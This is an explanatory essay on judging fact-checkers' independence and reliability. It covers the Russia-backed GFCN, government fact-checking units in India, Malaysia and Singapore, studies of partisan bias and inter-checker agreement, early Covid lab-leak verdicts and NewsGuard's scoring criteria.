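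At the launch, Zakharova said that more than 30 foreign journalists and investigators were members or collaborators. RMIT counted 49 members in July 2025. Later that year, Maiquel Rosauro of the Brazilian fact-checker Lupa counted 73, including a Venezuelan vice-minister and Lapsha Media, a project of ANO Dialog. Rosauro writes that both individuals and organisations can apply and that members pay an annual fee. The Russian Embassy in Nepal's *On the Code of Responsible Fact-Checking* says that applicants must sign the network's code, complete training and pass a check.

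Much of the Global Fact-Checking Network's (GFCN) *Code of responsible fact-checking* (2024) is standard for fact-checkers. It says members should be impartial, correct their errors and explain their methods. Rosauro says that the GFCN sets no criteria for citing sources, though the code does tell members to provide information about theirs. RMIT objects that the code doesn't require members to name their editorial staff, declare their funding or use the same method for every check. When members disagree about a fact, they decide jointly and involve the GFCN's management, so a member's own editor doesn't have the final say.

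The most damaging membership rule, which Rosauro found among the conditions for joining, requires members to obey Russian law wherever they live. Since March 2022, Russia has treated spreading "false information" about its army as a crime, and that December a Moscow court jailed the opposition politician Ilya Yashin for eight and a half years over a broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha. A member who keeps the rule can hardly publish a finding that Russian soldiers committed an atrocity. Even if every member is honest, a GFCN article that clears the army would therefore be about as likely to appear if the soldiers were guilty as if they were innocent, so it provides almost no evidence of their innocence.

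### The GFCN's case and its articles

The GFCN says it exists because Western fact-checkers are biased. Zakharova called their work "biased pseudo-fact-checking". Lucas Leiroz, a Brazilian member who wrote one of its training texts, argues that they enforce a "narrative monopoly" and that nobody can check claims about the war in Ukraine without knowing what happened there between 2014 and 2022. Western fact-checkers do take government money and may well share assumptions, and a check that leaves out history can mislead. But Leiroz also expects his readers to start from a conclusion about that history, that the invasion was a response to "evolving security dynamics" and not unprovoked aggression.

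Alexandre Guerreiro, a Portuguese lawyer and GFCN member, gave Rosauro (2025) a better defence of the network. He said that propaganda starts from an answer while the GFCN starts from a question, and that anyone who disagrees should identify the articles and say what is untrue in them.

DW's *Fact check* (2025) examined a GFCN article claiming that only 22% of Romanians supported aid to refugees and only 13% supported Ukraine's EU candidate status. The article cited the EU's 2024 Eurobarometer survey, but DW found much higher support in the survey itself. DW also examined an article that called the Soros family the "shadow organizer" of protests against Donald Trump in April 2025. Two groups behind the protests had received grants from the Open Society Foundations, but the grants were for general work, and the article ignored the many other organisers and funders.

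Rosauro describes three other weak pieces:

- Vasiliev, who signs himself Timofey V, rebutted the idea that a burning limousine in Moscow had been an attempt to kill Vladimir Putin. He was answering a story in The Sun, a British tabloid, which had not claimed that it was.
- An article accused the Norwegian broadcaster NRK of lying when it reported that ChatGPT spreads Russian propaganda. It left out the NewsGuard investigation on which NRK's report relied.
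- The GFCN backed Trump's claim that Volodymyr Zelensky had the support of only 4% of Ukrainians. It dismissed the poll that the Spanish fact-checker Maldita had cited against the claim, because the pollster had used the telephone.

Telephone polls in a country at war can't reach some people, and others may be afraid to answer frankly. But if the poll is worthless, nobody knows what Zelensky's support was. The GFCN offered no better survey, so its objection gave no reason to believe the figure of 4%.

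Fact-checks are a minority of what the network publishes. Of the 60 items on its site on 22 August 2025, Rosauro classed 19 as fact-checks and 20 as news about the GFCN's own activities. Seventeen of the 60 attacked the European Union, and together they contained at least 95 criticisms of news outlets, fact-checkers and social media platforms. Nilsson-Julien, in *Russia launches fact-checking website which conceals pro-Kremlin narratives*, reports that RSF looked at 39 articles in June and found that at least 15 mainly promoted the network and its members. Nilsson-Julien also describes an article that called the seizure of homes in occupied Mariupol "legal" without mentioning the occupation. A line at the bottom said that the article reflected its author's personal position, although under the GFCN's code members should not express personal opinions in what they publish.

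These reviewers have their own interests. Lupa belongs to the IFCN, Maldita held the chair of the EFCSN, and StopFake, which republished Rosauro's articles, is Ukrainian. DW is Germany's international broadcaster and is federally funded. An AI system that discounts the GFCN for its ties to a state should recognize that DW has state ties too. But a reader can check the Eurobarometer to see who is right. Not everything in the GFCN's articles is wrong, either. Van Zandt (2025), in *Global Fact Checking Network*, rates the site "Questionable" but grants that it sometimes cites real data and official statistics. An AI system could use a document that a GFCN article cites while giving no weight to the article's verdict.

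TASS co-founded the GFCN but treats it as an outside authority. TASS's *EU doubles censorship under guise of countering Russian threat* reports a GFCN "investigation" that the agency had "obtained". An assistant that retrieved both the TASS and GFCN pages would therefore have one source rather than two.

### Government units in India, Malaysia and Singapore

Governments elsewhere run fact-checking units that openly identify themselves and work in countries where others can, to varying degrees, contradict them. An assistant whose users ask about everyday rumours in Asia will encounter these units' verdicts far more often than the GFCN's.

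In April 2023, India's government issued rules to give its fact-checking verdicts legal force. They applied only to posts about the central government's business. A platform that kept up such a post after an official fact-check unit had marked it fake, false or misleading would have risked losing its legal protection for what users post. The comedian Kunal Kamra, who often mocks the government, and several media organisations challenged the rules. Two judges of the Bombay High Court split on the case in January 2024, and a third, Atul Chandurkar, ruled against the rules that September. One objection was that "fake, false or misleading" was too vague, and another was that the government would have been the judge in its own cause.

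The ruling left PIB free to publish its opinions, which seems sensible. A wrong PIB verdict can mislead people, but anyone can compare it with the disputed article while the article stays online, as Alt News did with the 52 apps. If the article had disappeared, an AI system searching for evidence might have found only PIB's denial.

Malaysia's communications regulator has run Sebenarnya.my, a website that responds to rumours, since 2017. In January 2025 the government added AIFA, a chatbot that answers questions about suspicious messages in Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil. The regulator also polices online content, so it may both declare a post false and ask a platform to remove it. Readers of the website can see that its answers come from the authorities, but a chatbot can make an official denial look like the result of an independent search. AIFA, and any assistant that draws on Sebenarnya.my,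 should tell users which agency issued the denial and whether anyone else has confirmed it.

Singapore's government has run Factually, a site that corrects claims about its policies, since 2012. A 2019 law, the Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act, lets a minister order a person who posted a false statement of fact to add a correction notice. The notice usually links to the government's explanation on Factually. Recipients who want to appeal to the High Court must first ask the minister to reconsider. The original post normally stays up beside the notice, which is better for readers than removal because they can see both versions. But the minister who orders the correction may be the one the post criticised.

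Singapore also has few fact-checkers who could contradict Factually. Black Dot Research's *Asian Fact-Checkers Network Conference 2025* (2025) describes the company as one of the country's few independent fact-checkers. If an assistant finds only Factually's account of a dispute, it can't conclude that nobody disagrees. Others may have looked into the matter and kept quiet, or may have lacked the staff to investigate.

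All these units, like PIB on bogus welfare schemes, are useful where the government knows the answer and has no reason to lie. A tax office knows whether it sent the text message that promises a refund. A disaster agency knows whether it has ordered an evacuation, and if there is a rumour that a dam has burst, the people who run the dam can usually answer faster than any journalist. Scammers often impersonate the state, and the state's denial is then close to first-hand evidence. An assistant would be foolish to withhold such a warning until an independent fact-checker confirmed it.

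The same agency can become a poor source on the same day. Suppose people start saying that the dam burst because the ministry ignored a warning from its engineers, or that the death toll is higher than the official count. The ministry's fact-checkers now have to judge their own employer, and they may get their answer from the officials accused in the rumour. The topic is still a flood, so a system that trusted government units on "disasters" but not on "politics" would miss the change. It should instead check, for each claim, whether the truth could embarrass the people who control the unit.

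Some claims that embarrass a government or party are false, and its fact-checkers can still rebut them convincingly by publishing evidence such as an engineers' report or hospital records.

### The charge against American fact-checkers

Conservatives in the United States have long accused fact-checkers of favouring Democrats. In June 2026 Holan, the IFCN's director, told the network's conference that fact-checkers had faced accusations of bias "even when we made every effort to be fair and nonpartisan", as Jacobson reported for PolitiFact. Graham (2026), in *LOL! PolitiFact Checkers Look Ridiculous Claiming We're So Fair and Nonpartisan!*, called this claim ridiculous and pointed out that Holan used to edit PolitiFact, the IFCN's sister organisation at Poynter. Graham edits NewsBusters, a site of the Media Research Center, a conservative group that fights what it sees as falsehoods and censorship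 in the news media. Both Holan and Graham therefore have a stake in the dispute, and Holan's statement that fact-checkers tried to be fair isn't evidence that they succeeded.

*Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (Chuai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) uses the largest dataset on the question, 35,014 statements rated between 2008 and 2023 by PolitiFact (22,561) and Snopes (12,453), another large American fact-checker. The researchers sorted every rating into true or false, counting "half true" and "mixture" as false, and searched the statements for the names of 3,703 Republican and Democratic politicians. They then used regressions to test whether false statements named politicians more often than true ones did, controlling for the year, statement length, the time until the next election and the habits of individual fact-checkers.

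About 27% of the statements named a politician. The two parties came up almost equally often, with 4,403 statements mainly naming Republicans and 4,455 mainly naming Democrats. But statements the fact-checkers rated false had 88% higher odds of mainly naming Democrats than statements they rated true, and 26.5% lower odds of mainly naming Republicans. The pattern held when the researchers left out the mixed ratings.

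Chuai and colleagues read their result as showing that the false statements tended to help Republicans and the true ones tended to help Democrats. The study counted the politicians whom a statement was about, and false statements about a politician are often attacks, so the result does not show that fact-checkers are hard on Democrats. One such attack in the data is a 2016 claim that WikiLeaks had shown John Podesta, who ran Hillary Clinton's campaign, rigging polls.

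They tested this reading by combining the party of the politicians named with a count of words that express anger, contempt or disgust. On average, false statements came out slightly pro-Republican and true ones slightly pro-Democratic. This is weak support, because a word count doesn't show whether the anger is aimed at the politician or at somebody else in the sentence. Of the 13,693 statements the researchers could trace to politicians, 8,053 came from Republicans and 5,640 from Democrats, which is consistent with the critics' complaint about who gets checked.

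None of these numbers can show bias by themselves. The number of false verdicts that a party receives is roughly

false verdicts = claims made × share that are false × chance that a false claim gets checked × chance that the checker then rates it false

A fact-checker isn't necessarily biased because it rates more of one party's claims false. Suppose Party A makes 200 false claims and Party B makes 100. A neutral fact-checker who examines a tenth of each party's false claims, and judges them all correctly, will rate 20 of A's claims false and 10 of B's. If each party instead makes 100 false claims, a fact-checker who dislikes A will reach the same counts by examining a fifth of A's false claims and a tenth of B's. Equal counts wouldn't prove fairness either, since a fact-checker could reach them by being more lenient toward the party that makes more false claims.

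The critics' best argument concerns how fact-checkers select claims. Fact-checkers choose from an almost unlimited supply and don't normally publish a list of the claims they passed over. A newsroom whose staff mostly share one outlook could get every verdict right and still leave readers with a false idea of which side lies more. Nobody outside could prove it, and the newsroom might not know it. War on Fakes could have deliberately chosen claims to mislead readers, but a fact-checker's choices can also mislead them unintentionally.

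Chuai and colleagues reply that the American right may simply spread more viral misinformation, and they cite earlier research that found so. The reply is plausible but partly circular, because some of that research relied on fact-checkers to decide what was false. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they warn that biased fact-checkers could distort other researchers' findings. Separating the two explanations would require a representative sample of all claims in circulation, judged by people who did not choose them, and nobody has one. For now, the evidence neither establishes nor refutes the charge of biased selection.

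An AI system should therefore not answer "Which party lies more?" by counting PolitiFact's verdicts. But doubts about how PolitiFact selects claims are a poor reason to reject its verdict on a single claim, because the user has already chosen the claim. The system should instead assess whether the evidence holds up and whether the fact-checker would have been equally strict with the other side. Some examples in the data are mildly reassuring. The fact-checkers upheld a complaint that Tony Evers, the Democratic governor of Wisconsin, had left $930 million of federal Covid relief unspent. They also rejected a claim linking six convictions to prosecutors' allegations of a criminal scheme centred on Scott Walker, his Republican predecessor. Four or five such cases would not show how the fact-checkers rule on average, but they do show that the verdicts don't always favour the same party.

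The same standard has to apply to the GFCN. Its 17 attacks on the European Union don't prove bias any more than PolitiFact's 8,053 ratings of Republicans do. The case against the GFCN is based on its false figures, its rules binding members to Russian law, and its president's search for people who shared his "views and values".

### Tests of independence that an outsider can apply

An AI system can look for evidence of independence in a fact-checker's archive, though it can't observe the newsroom. As with applicants for certification, the most useful evidence is a verdict against whoever controls or pays the fact-checker. For PIB, this would be a post confirming a report that a minister had denied; for the GFCN, an article finding that Russia's Defence Ministry had lied; and for a fact-checker that depends on Meta, a finding against Meta. No party owns PolitiFact, so the nearest equivalent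 is a verdict that hurts the side its critics say it favours.

A fact-checker's ruling against its own government or party is evidence of independence only if the ruling concerns something important. A government unit could easily build up a record of apparent independence by correcting a misprint in a ministry's press release every month. The system should also check whether the fact-checker has had occasion to make an important ruling against its own side. A new fact-checker may not have had one, in which case the lack of such rulings is not evidence for or against its independence.

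An AI system can learn more from a fact-checker's corrections by checking who benefited from the original mistakes. Careless mistakes should fall in all directions. If nine out of ten of a fact-checker's mistakes favoured its owner, something would be wrong even if it had corrected all ten. The system should also compare old copies of pages where it can, because a fact-checker that silently deletes or changes a bad verdict leaves no correction to count.

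It is quick to check whether a reader can find out who appoints a fact-checker's editor and who could close the organisation. War on Fakes disclosed neither. PIB and Factually pass this test because both openly say they belong to the government. That doesn't make them independent, but it lets a system identify which of their verdicts to doubt. A fact-checker that hides its owner is worse in this respect than one that discloses a bad owner, because the system can't identify its conflicts of interest and has to treat all its verdicts with caution.

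A fact-checker's choice of whom to check is the hardest thing to judge fairly. A system should first make its own list of claims, such as the most widely shared statements from each side of a dispute in a given month, before looking at which ones the fact-checker examined. Starting from the fact-checker's archive would hide everything it ignored. The list also has to fit the organisation's declared job. StopFake says it works on Russian disinformation, so its silence about a Ukrainian tax dispute means little, but PIB's remit should include false claims that ministers make in the government's favour.

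## How often fact-checkers agree, and what agreement proves

After searching a fact-checker's archive for signs of independence, an AI system can also compare that fact-checker's verdicts with those of others. Goldman counted agreement between experts as evidence for a novice, but showed that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if he would have agreed with the first even when the first was wrong.

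Studies of how often fact-checkers agree have reached very different results because they measured different things. One study found a single real conflict in 749 shared claims. In another, three professionals gave the same rating to fewer than half of the articles they examined. Agreement can mean choosing the same claims to check, or reaching the same verdict on claims that both chose. Fact-checkers may also agree less often when somebody else assigns the claims and nobody can see anyone else's answer.

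### Choosing the same claims

Two fact-checkers rarely examine the same claim. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) collects 118,112 fact-checks published in English between 1995 and 2025 by 39 organisations, all certified by the IFCN or the EFCSN. Only 2,977 of the 113,762 distinct claims (2.6%) appear in fact-checks from more than one organisation. The researchers matched claims using software with a strict threshold, so they probably missed some pairs.

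Even fact-checkers that cover the same country check few of the same claims. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared 11,639 Snopes articles with 10,710 from PolitiFact, all published between January 2016 and August 2022. It found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims, or 6.4%. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker, using only statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. PolitiFact had checked 1,178 of these and the Post 325, but they had only 77 in common.

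*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found far more overlap between PolitiFact and the Post, because the Post had tried to catalogue every false or misleading thing Donald Trump said as president. Its database had 30,573 entries and included 77.4% of 513 statements from Trump's first presidency that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse. Of 100 randomly chosen PolitiFact checks of Trump, FactCheck.org had covered only 21 and Snopes eight.

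So for most claims, an AI system will find one certified fact-checker's verdict or none. It should not treat the lack of a second verdict as a sign that others doubted the first. Claims that several organisations check tend to be popular and to look wrong, so fact-checkers who agree about them may agree less about other claims.

### Why 90% agreement can mean little

The highest agreement figures come from campaign advertisements. The American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns* covers 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012 that at least two of FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Post's Fact Checker had examined. The fact-checkers agreed on 95% to 100% of the claims, depending on the year and which fact-checkers were compared. Lee and colleagues report that Michelle Amazeen's research on ads from the same two campaigns also found consistent verdicts.

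These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the fact-checkers would agree by chance, which depends on how often they rate claims true. *Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found that only 8% of the claims in FACTors were rated "true", or 11% counting "mostly true". Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 fact-checks, the median was 1.1%. The overall share fell from 13% in 2015–2018 to 5% in 2022–2024. One exception to these low rates is Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no and rated 73.7% of its claims true.

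Suppose that two fact-checkers each rate 92% of claims false and 8% true, and that they hand out these labels at random. They will both say "false" to 84.6% of claims (0.92 × 0.92) and both say "true" to 0.6% (0.08 × 0.08). They will therefore agree about 85% of the time without having investigated anything. Kappa measures how far two raters improve on this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

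A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two fact-checkers agree on 90% of claims, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.853) ÷ (1 − 0.853), or about 0.32. If each had rated half the claims true, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

Out of 100 claims, these two fact-checkers both rate 87 false and three true, and they disagree on the other ten. Each rates eight claims true, but the other agrees on only three of those. Despite their 90% agreement, the pair would give little help to a user who wants to know whether a suspicious-looking story is true.

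Kappa can also be misleadingly low when almost every claim is false, because a few disagreements then reduce it sharply even if both fact-checkers are good. The example also simplifies real verdicts, since many of the 92% of claims in FACTors not rated "true" were misleading or partly true. An AI system should therefore measure agreement on "true" and on "false" separately, and be wary of comparing kappas from samples with very different mixes of claims.

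### Verdicts on shared claims

By Altuncu and colleagues' count, PolitiFact and the Post gave the same rating to 49 (64%) of the 77 statements in Lim's study that both had checked. In an early draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), Lim reported a kappa of 0.52 and called this much too low for social science research. In the published abstract, Lim was milder, writing that the fact-checkers did fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much worse on statements in the range of "half true" and "mostly false".

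Brazil's 2022 presidential debates provided a cleaner comparison, because every fact-checker heard the same statements at the same time. *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates* (Lelo, 2023) examined five Brazilian fact-checking groups. According to Altuncu and colleagues, 142 of the groups' 600 fact-checks overlapped, and the verdicts agreed in 97 of those, or 68%. Lelo calls this a "widespread lack of consistency" and blames conflicting methods and different readings of what the candidates meant.

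Some disagreements between fact-checkers come from the subject they are checking. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Marietta and others that examined how three American fact-checkers handled climate change, racism and the national debt. The fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the debt, and only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism. Climate change can be measured, but how much harm a debt will do depends on forecasts and on what people count as harm, so two honest fact-checkers can easily differ about it.

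Markowitz and colleagues compared how severely PolitiFact and the Post graded Trump's false statements, and found a moderate correlation of 0.45. Almost everything PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", its harshest verdict, also got a harsh rating from the Post, but the Post's ratings of statements PolitiFact called "half true" looked nearly random. For example, when Trump said he had won awards for environmental protection, the Post gave him four "Pinocchios", its worst ordinary rating. PolitiFact rated the claim "half true" because he had once received an award for donating land.

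The same study concludes that fact-checkers almost never disagree about whether a statement is true or false. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds because the Post's database contains only false and misleading statements. It therefore omits any statement that PolitiFact rated "false" but the Post would have rated "true". The researchers could test only for the opposite disagreement. They searched the database for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated "true" or "mostly true" and found one of them.

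### How 228 disagreements became one

Lee and colleagues' single conflict in 749 claims is the most favourable result for fact-checkers, and it depends on an adjustment. Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings to 521 of the claims, or 69.6%. Merging "false" with "mostly false" and "true" with "mostly true" still left 193 disagreements. The researchers then read all 228 pairs with different ratings and sorted them by cause:

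- In 98, Snopes had used a label that PolitiFact lacks, such as "miscaptioned" or "scam".
- In 59, the fact-checkers had focused on different parts of the claim.
- In 57, the key facts differed, so the claims were not really the same.
- In 13, Snopes had said "unproven" and PolitiFact "false".
- One was a contradiction.

Removing the 57 mismatches was clearly right. For example, Snopes had rated as true a claim that five people died during the riot at the US Capitol, and PolitiFact had rated as false a claim that only one person died. Most of the 98 differences in labels are also harmless, since "miscaptioned" and "false" will usually lead a reader to the same conclusion.

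The 59 differences in focus are harder to dismiss. Snopes rated a claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise "false", while PolitiFact rated it "mostly false" because members' office budgets had gone up. Both knew that salaries had not changed since 2009, so they agreed on the facts but not on how much credit the claim deserved. An AI system that reads both articles will detect this, but one that stores only the labels will record a disagreement and be unable to tell that it is small.

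"Unproven" and "false" are further apart, because readers should reject a false claim but wait for more evidence on an unproven one. In April 2021, Snopes rated as unproven a rumour that the rapper DMX had received a Covid-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it false. New evidence can justify such a change, but readers need to know what it was.

If differences in focus and timing count as disagreements, Snopes and PolitiFact disagreed on 73 of the remaining 692 claims, or about one in ten. Very few of these disagreements would have led readers to opposite conclusions. Even the one contradiction was about what Ben Carson, a Republican politician, meant by "anyone" when he wrote that anyone involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes thought he meant illegal immigrants and rated a claim to that effect "mostly true", while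 PolitiFact thought "anyone" could include any American and rated it "mostly false".

Another problem with the adjustment is that the researchers hand-checked only the disagreements. When they tested their matching software on Lim's data, a quarter of the pairs it matched were different claims. At that rate, about 187 of the 749 matches would be wrong, and the researchers found only 57 of these. The other 130 or so would be among the "agreements", where Snopes and PolitiFact had each called a different claim false. The real number of shared claims may therefore be well below 749, though this does not suggest that the researchers missed any conflicts.

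### Working blind on assigned articles

Fact-checkers choose what to publish and can read one another's work first, and both can make them more likely to agree. Two research teams removed these influences by hiring professional fact-checkers and telling them what to check.

For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (2021), Allen, Arechar and colleagues gave three freelance fact-checkers 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles from a pool that favoured political and health stories, viral posts and items its software had flagged as possibly misleading. The fact-checkers spent up to 30 minutes on each article. They discussed some of their disagreements on a trial set of 20, then worked separately on the rest. All three chose the same label (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42%, and all three chose different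 labels for 8.7%. The kappa, calculated with a version for more than two raters, was 0.38.

The researchers also had the fact-checkers score each article's accuracy on a scale. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' scores was 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones. Discussions during the trial had shown that disagreements came more from reasoned differences of opinion than from carelessness.

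Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, needed verdicts on articles published only a day or two earlier. They hired six fact-checkers from leading national media organisations, and most of the six rated each article as "true", "false or misleading" or "could not determine". Their agreement (kappa) was 0.42. In the first experiment, the majority rated 102 articles true, 37 false or misleading, and 16 impossible to determine, so a shortage of "true" verdicts cannot explain the low kappa.

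Other expert panels have agreed about as much. When evaluators for *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI-written news, verified claims, their agreement was 0.39 on a similar statistic. In a study by Renault and colleagues that Wack and Warren cite, hired fact-checkers agreed 59.3% of the time.

These results look much worse than one conflict in 749, but the raw figures are close:

| Study | Who chose the items | Items compared | Same verdict |
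|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | The fact-checkers | 77 | 64% |
| Lelo | The fact-checkers | 142 | 68% |
| Lee and colleagues, before adjustment | The fact-checkers | 749 | 70% |
| Allen and colleagues | Facebook and the researchers | 207 | 63% for an average pair |

(The last figure follows from the shares above, since one pair in three matches when two of the three fact-checkers agree.) Much of the apparent gap therefore comes from how researchers count disagreements. Lee and colleagues discounted nearly all of the disagreements they found after reading the articles, but nobody did the same for the blind ratings. A similar check would probably have shown that some of the splits between "false" and "misleading" were as minor as the one over congressional pay.

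The blind ratings are still somewhat worse than the table suggests, because the hired fact-checkers had only four labels and ought to have agreed more often. But their job was also harder. A newsroom can drop a claim it cannot settle, but they had to give an answer on every article. They also had to judge whole articles, which may contain one false sentence among twenty true ones. The fact-checkers hired by Aslett and colleagues often worked before anybody had published a fact-check they could consult.

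They also worked alone, whereas the fact-checkers interviewed for *Show Me the Work* (2025) mostly described the final verdict as a group decision. Some found it hard to say how they reached it, and one mentioned "instinct". An editor who asks whether "false" is too strong will bring a newsroom's verdicts closer to its past ones, and perhaps to those of other newsrooms.

An AI system should use the agreement figure that fits its task. If several organisations have published on a viral rumour, they will probably agree on the substance. Because they so rarely disagree outright, the system should read both articles to find out why when one says "true" and another says "false". A single person's rating of a fresh political story is much less reliable, but averaging several people's ratings helps a good deal. Allen and colleagues had four experienced journalists rate the same 207 articles as the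 three fact-checkers. The two groups' average scores correlated at 0.81, although individual members of either group agreed much less.

### Agreement from shared sources and outlooks

None of these studies measured whether the fact-checkers were right. *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (Amazeen, 2015) defended fact-checkers against critics who thought their methods too unscientific to be worth keeping. One of those critics, Uscinski, replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* (2015) that Amazeen had tried to infer accuracy from agreement, and that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as easily as shared access to the truth.

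Uscinski is right that agreement alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, but "just as easily" goes too far because other evidence can help. Allen and colleagues also asked 1,128 ordinary Americans to rate the headlines and opening lines of the same articles, then averaged their ratings in groups with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When people could see who had published the article, the average ratings of groups of 22 or more correlated better with the fact-checkers' average than the fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another. The comparison slightly favors the groups, because an average of three fact-checkers is steadier than any one of them. But if the fact-checkers had agreed mainly because of a liberal outlook, politically balanced groups should not have matched their ratings so well.

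The same experiment also lends Uscinski some support. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even about non-political articles. Either the fact-checkers leaned towards the Democrats' view or the Democrats in this sample were better at spotting false stories. The experiment cannot show which, because it measured accuracy only against the fact-checkers' ratings.

Altuncu and colleagues tried to test outlook more directly by running the text of the fact-checks in FACTors through a language model trained to detect political bias. The model placed more organisations on the left than on the right, though it placed a significant number on the right. This is weak evidence, because such a model may classify an article that refutes a Republican politician as left-wing however accurate the article is.

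Shared sources are easier to detect than shared outlooks. PolitiFact's article on DMX cited the earlier one from Snopes, so the two were not fully separate investigations. Citing an earlier fact-check does no harm if the second fact-checker looks for new evidence. A later section on the mathematics of shared error covers how much a system should discount verdicts that rest on the same source.

Panels of AI models can also agree on an error. *JuryProbe* (2026) describes cases in which three models, judging from memory, all accepted altered facts. In one case, they accepted that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on 14 July 2013, although the date in the reference text was 12 July. All three rejected the claim once they could read the reference. A developer who treated unanimity as a sign of accuracy would have accepted the wrong date.

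### Early verdicts on the origin of Covid-19

The best-known case of shared overconfidence concerns the idea that Covid-19 came from a laboratory. In September 2020 the virologist Li-Meng Yan said on Fox News that the virus was man-made. PolitiFact rated this "pants on fire", but eight months later it removed the fact-check from its database. In an editor's note, it explained that its sources had included researchers who said that nobody could have manipulated the virus, and that more people now disputed this. It now considered Yan's claim unsupported by evidence and in dispute.

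Two scientific publications from early 2020 strongly influenced journalists. A statement in The Lancet condemned "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. One of its organisers, Peter Daszak, ran a group that had passed American research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. The Lancet published a fuller disclosure of his interests only in June 2021. The other, a paper in Nature Medicine, argued from the virus's genome that nobody had engineered it. The paper also described all laboratory scenarios as implausible.

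The genetic argument was much stronger against engineering than against an accidental leak. A natural virus collected from bats could have escaped from a laboratory, and its genome might look much the same as if it had never been there. Fact-checkers and reporters who treated "made in a lab" and "leaked from a lab" as one conspiracy theory used evidence against the first claim to dismiss the second. Some fact-checkers were more careful. In spring 2020, the Post's Fact Checker called an accidental release "doubtful", which left room for later evidence.

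Nobody has shown that the virus came from a laboratory, so the harsh verdicts may still be right about its origin. An expert group at the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that the evidence pointed towards animals, but the group could not rule out a leak without information that China had not provided. The CIA had said in January, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. Fact-checkers who rated the laboratory claim "false" in 2020 should have rated it "unproven", which is what the evidence supported.

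An AI system that counted verdicts in 2020 would have become more confident with each new fact-check, even though many of them relied on the same few virologists. It could have done better by following the citations, which would have shown how few original sources there were, that one organiser had a stake in the answer, and that the genetic evidence did not address an accidental leak. It could have learned all this without expertise in virology, although it would have needed that expertise to judge the genetic argument itself.

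### The missing comparison with state-run fact-checkers

None of these agreement studies compares a state-run fact-checker with an independent one on the same claims. FACTors includes only certified organisations, which leaves out PIB and the GFCN. It also lacks the state-funded DW, because the researchers had trouble connecting to its server. The high agreement between American fact-checkers therefore doesn't indicate how often PIB would agree with Alt News.

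A simple percentage would be a poor way to find out, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that PIB and an independent fact-checker have both examined 100 claims. Ninety are about bogus welfare schemes, and both correctly rate them false. The other ten are reports that embarrass a ministry. PIB calls all ten false, while the independent fact-checker finds that eight are true. The two agree on 92 of the 100 claims, but on only two of the ten embarrassing reports. Because PIB said "false" every time, chance agreement is also 92%, so kappa is zero.

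A researcher could actually run this study using claims that both PIB and Alt News have checked, separating those that would embarrass the government if true from the rest. The researcher would also need judges who could settle each claim from documents and witnesses without knowing which fact-checker had reached which verdict. Otherwise the study would show that the two disagree about the embarrassing claims, but not which of them is wrong.

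## How reliability scores for sources are made

Without a study that compares PIB and Alt News on the same claims, a developer who wants a numerical reliability score for either may use a source rating. Several organisations publish these ratings for thousands of websites, and a program can look one up instantly.

### NewsGuard's nine criteria

NewsGuard's analysts score a site from 0 to 100 by deciding whether it meets each of the nine criteria in NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*. The site gets all the points for a criterion or none. It also gets the points if a criterion doesn't apply, such as labelling advertisements when the site has none.

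NewsGuard calls a site unreliable if it scores below 60. It used to show these sites in red and all others in green, but readers now see the exact score, according to NewsGuard's *Note to Users*. This is an improvement, because a site gets all or none of the points for each criterion, so one decision can change its score sharply. In 2024 The New York Times fell from 100 to 87.5 when NewsGuard decided that it no longer separated news from opinion clearly enough. The same decision would have taken a site from 65 to 52.5 and changed its label from reliable to unreliable. *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard* audited the ratings from 2019 to 2024 in nine countries. It found that a few very popular sites, such as Breitbart in the United States and Bild in Germany, score close to 60, so re-rating one of them can change a study's results.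 The audit considers the ratings reasonably stable since 2022, and recommends using the full score and recording its date.

If an analyst thinks a site may fail a criterion, they try to contact the site for comment before NewsGuard publishes the rating. NewsGuard prints relevant replies in its written assessment and publishes later complaints on its website. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review every assessment. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after talking to its analysts. Like the IFCN's applicants, some presumably made the changes to pass.

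Two of the criteria are a poor fit for fact-checkers. To get the 12.5 points for corrections, a site normally has to publish at least one a year. The 19 EFCSN members that published none in 21 months would apparently fail this criterion, including any that had made no mistakes. Another five points depend on naming the people who produce the content. NewsGuard admits that a highly professional site in a dangerous country may get 95 instead of 100 for not naming them.

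Rated sites don't pay for their scores. According to Andrew Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026), NewsGuard earns its money from subscriptions to its browser extension and newsletter and from licensing its data to companies. Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which has been in a legal fight with NewsGuard since 2025. NewsGuard has rated more than 35,000 publishers, according to the order.

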